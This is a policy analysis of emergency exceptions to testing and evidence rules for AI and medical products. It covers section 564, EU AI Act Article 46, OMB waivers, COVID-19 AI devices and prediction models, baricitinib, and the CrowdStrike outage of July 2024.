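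The threat of lawsuits may partly make up for the missing review. Kayam and Johnson explain that a 2005 law, the PREP Act, protected makers of devices with emergency authorisation against product liability claims over COVID-19. They advised developers of other digital tools to plan for such claims. If they are right, makers whose products had skipped individual review were also more exposed to lawsuits, which gave them a reason to test. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and the patient has to find out that the software was at fault.

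The FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion at any time. The COVID-19 enforcement policies covered by its transition plan are no longer in effect.

### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including triage of emergency patients, some police work, and safety components of critical infrastructure. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Outside assessors mainly handle biometric systems and products, such as medical devices, that already need outside certification.

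*Article 46* of the EU AI Act allows a system to be used before its assessment is complete. A national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale in a member state, may authorise a specific system on its own territory for exceptional reasons of public security, protection of life and health, environmental protection, or protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. A cyberattack on a power grid could therefore qualify, although it could not trigger section 564. The applicant must justify the request. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment, which it must do without undue delay.

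The authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If there is an objection, or if the Commission thinks the decision breaks EU law, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified. If it finds that it was not, the national authority must withdraw the permission. The Commission and other member states can therefore contest an emergency permission, which section 564 does not provide for, though the system may already be in use during the dispute.

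In a justified situation of urgency, such as a specific and imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission, provided they request it during or after the use without undue delay. This exception does not cover hospitals or electricity companies. If the market surveillance authority refuses permission, the police or civil protection authority must stop using the system immediately and discard all its results and outputs.

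The duty to discard outputs removes some of the incentive to use a doubtful system before asking permission, because the user may have to give up what it produced. This works well for a list of suspects that nobody has acted on yet, but does much less after a rescue team has searched the wrong building on the system's advice. Discarding the outputs could also destroy the best evidence of how the system failed, unless investigators may keep a copy, which Article 46 does not provide for.

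For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices, the emergency exceptions in those laws apply instead of Article 46. A triage program sold as a medical device would have to use the emergency exception in medical-device law.

For now Article 46 has almost nothing to suspend, because the main duties it was written to relax, the rules for high-risk systems, do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as policing and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment did not postpone Article 46 itself, which has been in force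 since August 2026.

The amendment also confirms a grace period that could matter more than the exception. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private ambulance company that buys dispatch software during a crisis in early 2027 could still be using it years later without a conformity assessment under the Act or an emergency permission. Other laws, such as those on medical devices and data protection, would still apply.

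### Waivers in US federal agencies

American agencies that use AI follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use and write an impact assessment. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train staff, and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not require intelligence agencies to follow these practices.

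An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a specific system after consulting other relevant officials. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision to anyone more junior.

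The memorandum does not require an emergency, and neither finding requires evidence that the system works. An officer who cites a risk to safety or rights must at least compare the danger of skipping a test with the danger of waiting for it, while one who cites an impediment to operations only has to show that the test impedes them. The memorandum also makes this officer responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency. Combining that job with the power to waive checks is a weak arrangement for an emergency, when the pressure to adopt is greatest.

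The safeguards are mainly record-keeping and reporting. The officer must keep a central list of waivers, reconsider each one if conditions change significantly, and certify every year that it remains valid. Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, the officer must report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as the law allows, or state that it has no waivers. Outsiders can therefore learn of a waiver, but usually only after the system is in use.

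Small pilots have a separate exemption. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. The agency should let people opt in or out where possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. Used well, the exemption is close to a staged rollout. But the memorandum does not define "limited", so an agency under pressure could call almost any first deployment a pilot.

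Agencies have disclosed very few waivers. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline of 3 April 2026 and checked their published inventories. Most did not mention waivers. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. It waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it is unclear why the tool needed a waiver, and nothing in the account suggests an emergency. Several large departments, including Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services, had published no update by then, so the true number of waivers could be higher.

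Agencies can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a use is not high-impact. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and that the Environmental Protection Agency had done the same with a records system. Those decisions may well have been correct. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the director of the government's personnel office, explains how to classify uses in recruitment. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and reaches a conclusion from it. But if officials in practice just ratify the output, the use is high-impact regardless of the written procedure.

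That distinction is easily lost in a crisis. Suppose a disaster agency uses AI to summarise claims for emergency aid, and staff read every file before deciding. After a hurricane the number of claims rises twentyfold, and staff begin approving the summaries unread. The use is now high-impact, although nobody has changed the software or asked for a waiver.

Individual agencies can make waivers harder or easier to get. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Kupor's memorandum offers model wording in which an agency states which checks will stay in place and how long the waiver should last, two useful limits that M-25-21 does not impose. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the federal response to disasters, has loosened its rules. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports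 that its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its prohibitions on particular uses, and that experts are alarmed. This power extends beyond the safety practices that M-25-21 allows agencies to waive, to uses that the department had banned.

### Less proof or later proof?

| Rule | Trigger | What it accepts | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
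| Section 564 | Declared emergency or threat involving a disease or a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent | Reasonable belief that the product may be effective and that benefits outweigh risks | FDA, after the Health Secretary's declaration | End of the declaration, or revocation |
| Enforcement discretion | FDA's choice | A judgment that the class of products, or of changes, carries little risk | FDA | FDA changes the policy |
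| Article 46, permission first | Exceptional reasons, such as protection of life | The authority's conclusion that the system meets the normal requirements | National market surveillance authority | Limited period, or withdrawal |
| Article 46, use first | Urgent threat | Nothing before use | Police or civil protection body, then the authority | Refusal stops use at once |
| M-25-21 waiver | No emergency needed | Written finding that a safety practice would raise overall risk or block critical work | Agency's chief AI officer | Revocation, or failure to certify it each year |
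| M-25-21 pilot | Small trial use | Certification by the chief AI officer | Agency's chief AI officer | End of the pilot |

A rule only postpones proof if somebody must still produce the same proof later and loses permission by failing to. On paper, Article 46 meets this test because the requirements stay the same, the assessment is already under way, and the permission is tied to finishing it. But the authority has to conclude that the system complies before anyone has finished the assessment that would normally show it. It will have to rely on partial evidence, so for a while the public gets less assurance than usual. The deadline for finishing the assessment, "without undue delay", is also loose for a provider whose product is already in use.

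Section 564 lowers the standard of proof itself. A manufacturer has to meet the ordinary standard only if it wants to keep selling after the declaration ends. A declaration lasting nearly seven years outlasts many versions of a program, so an AI product could be authorised, widely used and replaced without anyone ever showing that it worked. A small manufacturer might also have little reason to pay for a trial that could lose it the authorisation, unless the FDA makes data collection a condition.

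Enforcement discretion removes the individual check for as long as the policy lasts. An M-25-21 waiver can do the same for any practice it covers. The effect depends on the practice waived, since an agency that skips an independent review may still have good test results, while one that skips testing may have none. The yearly certification comes closest to an expiry clause, but the officer has to confirm only that the reasons for the waiver still hold. An agency could renew a testing waiver every year on the grounds that testing would still disrupt its work, without learning anything more about the system.

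## What happened to evidence standards during COVID-19?

The FDA applied the "may be effective" standard several hundred times during the pandemic. Its published records show how much evidence it accepted. Researchers later tested some of the AI tools that hospitals had adopted.

### The authorisation record

The broadest survey of these decisions is *Emergency Use Authorizations of COVID-19-Related Medical Products* (2022), a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Itay Moshkovits and Daniel Shepshelovich. They used the FDA's website to classify the evidence for each of the 393 COVID-19 products that the agency authorised between 1 January 2020 and 22 January 2021. On 1 October 2021 they checked which authorisations were still in effect. The table uses figures from CIDRAP's news report on the letter, *Most COVID-related EUAs backed by low-quality data, review finds*.

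| Product type | Authorised | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 329 | Comparison with an already authorised test (254); laboratory studies (47) |
| Medical devices | 54 | None documented (32); laboratory data only (20) |
| Drugs and vaccines | 10 | Mostly randomised trials (7) |

Comparing a new test with an authorised one shows only how often the two agree. If the authorised test misses one infected person in five and the new test always gives the same result, the new test also misses one in five, yet its application reports 100% agreement. Moshkovits and Shepshelovich therefore concluded that the tests' true sensitivity and specificity "can only be approximated".

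The result for devices looks worse, but "none documented" refers only to the public file, and the FDA may have seen data it did not post. Many of the devices were also products such as masks and ventilators, which engineers can largely check with bench tests. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that only 4% of the device authorisations had clinical data, which would be two of the 54. That looks slightly low, because the documents for at least three AI products authorised in the period cite past patient records. The researchers may have used a stricter definition of clinical data.

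They considered weak data reasonable at the start of a pandemic, when hospitals urgently need tests and would otherwise have to guess, but wanted the FDA to consider demanding stronger data once several products were on sale. When many tests are already available, another adds little and can still mislead people. Section 564 does not raise the standard automatically as products accumulate, because a product with emergency authorisation does not count as an approved alternative. The FDA would have to choose to raise it.

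By October 2021 the FDA had revoked 17 of the 393 authorisations, for two drugs, seven devices and eight diagnostic tests. FDAnews' *Most COVID-19-related EUAs Lack Strong Supporting Evidence, JAMA Article Says* attributes ten of the revocations to problems with effectiveness or safety. Revoked products had been authorised for a median of 230 days, according to CIDRAP. The low revocation rate is weak evidence that the other products worked, since the FDA could not act on failures that nobody was measuring. Parasidis and colleagues concluded that the agency cut corners on safety in some cases, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of their article, *Cutting Corners on COVID-19 Treatments?* (2023).

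### Antibody tests without review

The FDA at first dropped its own review of antibody tests, which look for signs in the blood of a past infection. Under a policy of 16 March 2020, a company could validate its own test, notify the agency and start selling it without applying for authorisation.

Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, later told the National Academies that government officials had promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, and that poorly performing products had flooded the market (*Use of EUA Authorities for Medical Devices*, 2021). People also used the tests to diagnose or rule out a current infection, which they can't do reliably because antibodies usually take a week or more to appear.

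On 4 May, the FDA changed its policy to require commercial makers of antibody tests to apply for authorisation within about two weeks of notifying the agency. This restored the review, but companies could still sell a test, and laboratories could still use it, before the review was finished.

The agency had followed a similar policy since 29 February for virus-detection tests that laboratories developed themselves. When its staff examined the first 125 authorisation requests from laboratories, they found problems with the design or validation of 82, about two-thirds. Some laboratories had not validated their tests at all. Others had validated them badly, and repeating the work revealed poor performance. These were early applications from laboratories under great strain, and a design problem does not always make a test inaccurate. Still, the review caught many problems that the laboratories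 had not.

Even the tests that the FDA did review needed less evidence than usual. According to Shuren's comparison, a developer without access to patient samples could use 30 positive and 30 negative samples prepared in a laboratory, whereas full authorisation would require a study of about 400 patients. By the rule of three, a test that detects all 30 positive samples could still have a miss rate of up to about 10%.

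Shuren concluded that someone needs to review tests before doctors use them, though regulators might instead certify trusted developers in advance. Shuren also compared the American response with South Korea's. The two countries had essentially the same validation requirements for tests that detect the virus, except that South Korea did not accept artificial samples because it had early access to samples from Chinese patients. But South Korea opened its emergency process only to commercial manufacturers and for only one month, and a central facility evaluated the clinical performance of every test seeking authorisation. South Korea had also invested in selected manufacturers beforehand. Independent checking did not make the country slow, since the first authorised tests came into use nationwide in early February 2020.

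### AI devices and the evidence for them

FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* (2023) lists at least four AI products that received emergency authorisation. The table gives the performance figures that the FDA or the maker published. For the two products that predict both breathing failure and dangerously low blood pressure, it gives only the figures for the breathing model.

| Product | What it looks for | Data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
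|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEFT | Weak pumping of the heart | Records of 52,870 patients | 83.3% | 84.9% | 40.8% |
| CLEWICU | Need for a breathing tube within 8 hours | Past intensive-care records | 53.7% | Not given | 4.7% |
| COViage | Need for a ventilator during the hospital stay | Past records from three hospitals | 72.0% | 50.9% | 18.6% |
| Tiger Tech COVID Plus | Signs linked to COVID-19 | 467 people without symptoms | 98.6% | 94.5% | 76% (calculated) |

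ELEFT had the strongest evidence. It uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to assess whether the left side of the heart is probably pumping out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Eko developed it with the Mayo Clinic and received the authorisation in May 2020, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA's list gives a date in March 2023 because a later authorisation names another company, Anumana. Anumana's *Instructions for Use ECG Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT)* (2023) reports a test of the tool on 52,870 patients. Attia and colleagues described a test set of exactly that size in *Nature Medicine* in 2019, so these patients almost certainly did not have COVID-19.

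That gap matters less for ELEFT than it would for a program predicting the course of a new disease, since a weak heart produces broadly similar electrical signs whatever else the patient has. The intended use was also cautious. In its *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2023), FDA told doctors to use the result to help decide who should have an ultrasound scan of the heart, and to confirm it before treating anyone, so a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary scan.

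The evidence for CLEWICU, made by the Israeli company CLEW Medical, was weaker. The FDA (2020) authorised it on 26 May 2020 based on past patient data and tests of how staff interacted with the software, and waived the usual manufacturing-quality rules. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020), dated 15 June, the breathing model caught 53.7% of the cases it was meant to predict. Only 4.7% of its warnings were correct, or about 20 false alarms for every true one.

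The predictive value is low partly because few patients need a breathing tube in any given eight hours. But the FDA had justified the authorisation partly by saying it expected the system to help in "reducing the false alarm rate". If a nurse spends five minutes checking each alarm, staff spend about an hour and 40 minutes on false alarms for each correct one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many correct warnings identify a problem staff had not already noticed. The published figures do not cover this.

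A week after the authorisation, CLEW told the FDA that the company's validation results needed correcting. The FDA accepted new performance tables on 30 June, in a letter that does not give the size of the changes (Zuckerman, 2020). The correction process worked, since the company reported the error and the agency updated the documents within a month. But the FDA had made its original decision using incorrect figures.

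COViage, from the American company Dascena, had been externally validated at three hospitals. It calculated each patient's risk once per stay from age, sex and five routine measurements such as heart rate. The FDA (2020) authorised it in September, noting that the result might become less relevant as the patient's condition changed.

COViage was externally validated but still inaccurate. The margins of error in the FDA's *COViage Instructions for Use* imply that the test of the breathing model included about 186 patients, 25 of whom went on a ventilator. The program flagged 18 of those 25 and 79 of the other 161. A flagged patient had about a 19% chance of needing a ventilator, compared with 13% for the whole group and 8% for unflagged patients. A doctor who already knew the patient's heart rate and breathing rate may have learned little from the flag. With only 25 ventilator cases, the true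 sensitivity could have been anywhere from 54% to 90%.

### What a red light means

The Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor was an armband for screening people who had passed a temperature check. Light sensors recorded the pulse for three to five minutes, and a machine-learning model checked for patterns linked to abnormal blood clotting, which is common in COVID-19. A red light meant the model had found these patterns, green meant it had not, and blue meant the result was inconclusive. In FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, Shuren suggested using it in schools, workplaces, theme parks, stadiums and airports.

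The main study tested 467 people in a hospital, 69 of whom had the virus. The FDA (2021) reported that the monitor's result matched a laboratory test for 98.6% of the infected people and 94.5% of the others. It gave a red light to 68 infected people and about 22 uninfected people, so 76% of red lights were correct.

At an airport, a much smaller share of people would be infected. Suppose 10,000 people go through screening and 1% of them, or 100, have the virus. If the hospital figures hold, the monitor flags about 99 of the 100. It also flags 5.5% of the 9,900 uninfected people, or about 545. Only 99 of the 644 people with a red light are infected, so the positive predictive value is about 15%. If only one person in 1,000 has the virus, that value drops below 2%.

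A green light would be more informative. On the same assumptions, about one in 6,700 people with a green light would be infected, compared with one in 100 of everyone screened. The monitor could therefore have been useful if people with a red light then took a proper test. It could have been harmful if a school sent those people home for two weeks or treated a green light as proof of safety. The FDA ruled out using the monitor to diagnose or exclude infection.

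In a second study, at a school, the monitor identified all seven infected people and raised no false alarms among the 412 others. The FDA called this "similar performance" in its announcement, but the false-alarm rates differ by far more than chance would explain. At the hospital's rate, the school would have had about 23 false alarms. One plausible reason is that people in hospital more often have other conditions that affect clotting, such as cancer or sepsis. The monitor's value at an airport therefore depended on which study's false-alarm rate applied to travellers. If the school's rate did, at least 58% of red lights would be correct when 1% of travellers are infected, using the rule of three to set an upper bound on the false-alarm rate.

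The seven infected people in the school are also too few to show much about how often the monitor misses cases, because even a monitor with a sensitivity of 65% would have about a 5% chance of catching all seven.

The FDA required Tiger Tech to run a follow-up study of its monitor in real use. The company had to compare 100 consecutive red lights and 1,000 consecutive green lights with same-day laboratory tests, and deliver the results in stages over the first year of distribution. The agency's letters to CLEW and Dascena required them to report adverse events but not to carry out such a study. Both companies' tools made predictions about patients whose outcomes hospitals would record anyway, so the data should have been easier to collect than for an armband at an airport.

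### What became of the authorisations

ELEFT shows that stronger evidence can follow emergency permission. In September 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared a closely related Anumana algorithm through the ordinary process, after a test on records from four American health systems. The algorithm had to exceed a preset target of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Among 13,960 usable records, it achieved 84.5% sensitivity and 83.6% specificity, very close to the figures for the emergency version. Its positive predictive value was lower, at 30.5%, because weak hearts were less common in this group.

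CLEWICU's ordinary review began before its emergency review. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2021) lists the application as received on 18 March 2020 and cleared on 9 January 2021. Emergency authorisation let hospitals use the software for more than seven of the almost ten months that the ordinary review took. According to Medical Laboratory Observer's *AI-based predictive analytics tool receives FDA 510(k) clearance* (2021), the clearance covered the model that predicts unstable blood pressure and circulation, so it is not evidence for the breathing model with the 4.7% predictive value.

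COViage and the Tiger Tech monitor were still on the FDA's list of emergency use authorisations in August 2023, after the public health emergency had expired. Both came under a declaration for general medical devices, which the FDA's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations for Medical Devices* (2023) dates to 24 March 2020. The FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* shows that the agency was still publishing notices of COVID-19 device authorisations in January 2026.

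The Health Secretary's determination of 29 June 2026 ends that declaration in December, along with two others, for diagnostic tests and protective masks, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026). Any of the four AI products that still relies on emergency permission will then lose it, unless the FDA's transition policy covers the product. Authorisations for drugs and biological products last until 29 June 2027. The government's reason, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), is that approved COVID-19 treatments are now widely available. This reason concerns the emergency, so a hospital cannot infer from it whether a particular device ever worked.

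### How prediction models did in independent reviews

Most pandemic AI never went through emergency authorisation. Researchers published hundreds of models, and hospitals could build their own or switch on a tool in software they already had. Several academic groups tried to work out which models could be trusted.

Laure Wynants and colleagues published the largest of these reviews, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (*BMJ*, 2020), and updated it as new studies appeared. The final version, from 2022, covered 731 new models or tests of existing ones, from 412 studies. The models ranged from simple scores to deep learning. In it, the reviewers concentrated on the 606 entries that predicted who would catch the disease or how it would progress. They judged 545 of these to have a high risk of bias, 32 an unclear risk, and only 29 a low risk.

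A high risk of bias means readers cannot rely on the reported performance, though the model may still work. The most common problem, found in 408 entries, was too few patients. In 338, the researchers evaluated performance badly or incompletely, for example by leaving out calibration.

Even among studies with a low risk of bias, models performed worse on new patients. Newly developed models had a C index (equal to the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome) of 0.77 to 0.93, compared with 0.56 to 0.78 in external validations. These ranges mostly describe different models, so the gap does not measure how much any one model's performance dropped. Still, a hospital that relied on a developer's own figures would probably have overestimated how well the model would work.

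The review did find models that performed adequately in sound studies, including QCovid, which estimated the risk of serious illness in the general population, and the ISARIC 4C deterioration model for hospital patients. British researchers built both during the pandemic from large sets of health records. Their success suggests that good models were scarce less because time was short than because most teams each used data from only a few hundred patients at their own hospital.

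Medical imaging had a worse record. Michael Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020, kept 415 after an initial screening, and then dropped all but 62 for poor quality or documentation. They concluded in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans* (2021) that none of the models in those 62 papers was of potential clinical use.

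Roberts and colleagues traced much of the trouble to public image collections. Some teams used X-rays of adults with COVID-19 as the positive cases and X-rays of children aged one to five as the comparison, so a model could score very well by telling adults from children. Other collections combined existing ones under a new name, so the same image could be in both the training set and the test set. A model could then score well by recognising images it had already seen.

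In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained models the way published studies had, taking positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The AUC was about 0.99 on images from those sources that had not been used in training, but it fell to the 0.70s on images from other hospitals.

They then found that, besides the lungs, the models relied on the markers that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right, and on other features near the edges of the image. When the researchers used image-generating networks to change X-rays so that a model would switch its answer, the changes included these markers and text. A marker can reveal which hospital took an X-ray, and in the training data the hospital was a good guide to whether the patient had COVID-19.

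A hospital's own test would miss such a shortcut if, for example, all its COVID-19 patients were X-rayed lying down, with a portable machine. DeGrave and colleagues exposed the problem using existing images from elsewhere.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

The Epic Deterioration Index was already part of hospitals' software when the pandemic began. Epic, an American medical-records company, had developed it from the records of earlier patients. Every 15 minutes, it combines vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' observations into a score from 0 to 100 for a ward patient's risk of deteriorating. In April 2020, Casey Ross of the health news outlet STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using the index for COVID-19 patients while many were still trying to find out whether it worked for those patients. A review of AI ethics by Gupta, Ganapini and Sweidan (2021) included an article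 headlined *How a largely untested AI algorithm crept into hundreds of hospitals*.

In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* (2021), Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the index on 392 hospital stays between 9 March and 20 May 2020. In 103 of those stays, the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index had an AUC of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84). This was a respectable result and better than the best external validation in the review by Wynants and colleagues, although the outcomes and patients differed.

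The results were less encouraging at a usable threshold. About 14% of patients scored above 68.8 at some point, and 74% of them went on to deteriorate, typically about a day later, so warnings were usually right and came early enough to help. But only 39% of the 103 patients who deteriorated ever crossed this threshold, so about 63 got no warning. A much lower threshold helped identify a small group of low-risk patients.

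Singh and colleagues concluded that the index could identify some patients at high or low risk, but that its low sensitivity limited its use as an early-warning system. A ward could reasonably have used a high score as a reason to look at a patient sooner, but it would have been dangerous to move a patient to less closely watched care because of a moderate score. Hospitals that adopted the index before anyone had measured these figures could not know which uses were safe.

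The study needed only ten weeks of patients from one medical centre, and the index was already calculating their scores. Other hospitals using Epic's software could have run the same check in shadow mode during the first wave, or pooled their results to get an answer sooner. Staff time was scarce, but the delay was not due to a lack of patients or data.

### Harm shown and benefit never shown

None of these evaluations was designed to detect whether a model had killed or injured patients, and none found that one had. Wynants, Roberts, DeGrave and Singh, with their colleagues, all studied how well models predict or how well researchers had tested them. Showing harm would require comparing patients treated with and without the tool, or tracing individual deaths or injuries to its output.

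The strongest evidence of harm in the authorisation record concerns other products. The FDA revoked ten authorisations over safety or effectiveness, including the one for hydroxychloroquine. Antibody tests gave people wrong or irrelevant information about whether they were infected, and some of those people probably passed the virus on, but nobody knows how many. The effects of England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm were easier to see, because students could compare their results with their teachers' predictions the same day.

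The better-supported criticism of the AI tools is that nobody had shown a benefit. A hospital could have had good reasons to try CLEWICU or the Epic index, and doctors who treated the score as one piece of information among many may have avoided serious mistakes. But the lack of reported deaths is weak evidence of safety, since such deaths are hard to trace to a score. Even a tool that does nothing adds work for exhausted staff, who have to install it, answer its alarms and explain it to colleagues.

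A hospital has reason to switch off a tool when there is evidence that it does harm, and to measure its results when there is no evidence that it helps. Hospitals could not justify continuing to use tools for months without either stating the risk or running a study, when they were already treating the patients whose data could have shown whether the tools helped.

### Baricitinib

One of the pandemic's clearest AI successes came from BenevolentAI, a London company whose software extracted relationships between drugs, proteins and diseases from scientific papers and databases. In early 2020 its researchers used the software to look for approved drugs that might stop the new coronavirus from entering cells. Peter Richardson and colleagues published the result in *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease* (*The Lancet*, February 2020).

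The researchers focused on AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in material from outside, including viruses. The software's database contained 378 compounds that block AAK1. Of these, 47 were approved medicines, and six blocked the protein strongly. The researchers set aside several because effective doses would probably be too toxic. They favoured baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, because ordinary doses should be enough and because it also reduces inflammation. The software assisted the search, but people made the final selection.

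At that point the only evidence for the drug was a plausible mechanism. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* notes that regulators had already approved the drug for other conditions, so doctors could legally have prescribed it straight away. But it weakens parts of the immune system, which could have made an infection worse, and only trials could show whether it helped overall.

An American government trial, ACTT-2, randomly assigned 1,033 hospital patients to the antiviral drug remdesivir with either baricitinib or a placebo. Patients on baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days, compared with eight for those on the placebo. Within 28 days, 5.1% of the baricitinib group and 7.8% of the placebo group had died, but chance could explain that difference. The FDA authorised the combination in November 2020, nine months after baricitinib was first suggested as a treatment.

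A second trial, COV-BARRIER, included 1,525 patients. It found no significant effect on its main outcome, progression to more intensive breathing support or death, but 8% of patients given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13% of those given placebo. Because death alone was not the main outcome, that result needed confirmation. RECOVERY, a trial of 8,156 patients, confirmed it in 2022. In that trial, 12% of patients given baricitinib died, compared with 14% of those given usual care. Most patients in both groups were also receiving a steroid such as dexamethasone, so baricitinib saved lives on top of a treatment that already worked. The FDA fully approved baricitinib for hospitalised adults in May 2022.

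A mistake by the AI search would have been tolerable because doctors did not have to trust its suggestions. A bad one would have taken up a place in a trial, and the randomised results would have shown that the drug failed. The Epic index's output, by contrast, went to the ward without first passing through such a trial. The trials tested whether baricitinib helped patients, not whether it worked by the mechanism the software had predicted. Much of the benefit may come from calming inflammation, the effect for which doctors were already prescribing it, rather than from blocking the virus's entry through AAK1.

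## What do cyberattacks push organisations to deploy untested?

Testing baricitinib properly took about two years, and the pandemic lasted long enough for the results to be useful. A company under cyberattack may have only hours to decide whether to install a patch (a software fix) or an update to its security product. AI systems now find many of the flaws that prompt these decisions and write some of the patches.

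### The defender's dilemma

Machines stay open to attack until they are patched, but a faulty patch can take them down. The pressure to patch quickly is greatest once attackers are using a flaw. The alert *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations to act promptly on flaws in two networking products because attackers were already exploiting two of the flaws.

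Whether a company should test a patch during a cyberattack depends heavily on the speed of the attack. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and one patch in 1,000 crashes every machine that installs it. Installing an untested patch everywhere at once would crash 10 machines on average. Suppose also that an hour of testing would catch any such fault, and that a takeover is as bad as a crash. Testing is worth the delay if attackers take over 5 machines an hour, but at 20 an hour the company should install the patch untested. In the slower attack, a staged rollout does almost as well as testing. If the company patches 100 machines, waits an hour and then patches the rest, it loses about 5 machines on average.

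The result is different for a supplier that updates 8 million machines. At the same fault rate, each update crashes 8,000 machines on average. An hour's staged rollout is therefore worth it unless attackers would take over more than about 8,000 machines in that hour, or 800 if a takeover is ten times as bad as a crash. A fast-spreading worm could do that, but most attacks would take over far fewer. The supplier may not know its fault rate either, since by the rule of three it would need 3,000 clean releases to confirm a rate that low.

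### Why security products have a fast path

Attackers change their methods faster than security companies can finish and certify new versions of their programs, so the companies also send out small updates between versions. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes both kinds of release. A new version of the company's sensor, the program that watches a computer for intrusions, goes through functional, stress and performance tests, as well as fuzzing, in which testers feed it large amounts of random or malformed input. It must then pass Microsoft's certification programme for Windows.

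CrowdStrike uses the faster route for what it calls Rapid Response Content, files of pattern-matching rules that define what an installed sensor looks for. The company classes these files as "configuration data", not code. The certification tests use the latest rule files available at the time, but they cannot cover files issued later.

This lighter treatment is unreasonable because a bad rule can do more than miss an attack or raise a false alarm. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid attempt to read memory can stop the whole computer. A data file that triggers such an attempt can do as much damage as bad code.

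### The CrowdStrike outage

That happened on 19 July 2024 because of a mistake made in February, when version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for rules about attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The template defined 21 input fields, but the code that filled them in supplied only 20 values.

CrowdStrike's tests did not reveal the mismatch because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never tried to read the 21st value. The first rules sent to customers also had a wildcard there, so although they worked normally, they gave no evidence that a rule without one would work.

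On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets of matching criteria to customers without a staged rollout. One of them required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic checker, the Content Validator, had passed both. It relied on the same wrong definition, with 21 fields, so it could not detect the mismatch. On each affected computer, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

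The update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated the number at about 8.5 million. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

| What went wrong | What CrowdStrike changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| The definition listed 21 fields and the code supplied 20 | Automatic count of the fields whenever engineers build the sensor | 27 July |
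| The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it | Length check added | 25 July, with a fix for existing versions due by 9 August |
| Every test had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests with a specific value in each field | By 6 August |
| The validator relied on the wrong definition | New checks on the number of fields | Due by 19 August |
| The company stress-tested each template with only one set of rules | Tests of every new set of rules | By 6 August |
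| The update had no staged rollout | Release to a test group, then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each | By 6 August |

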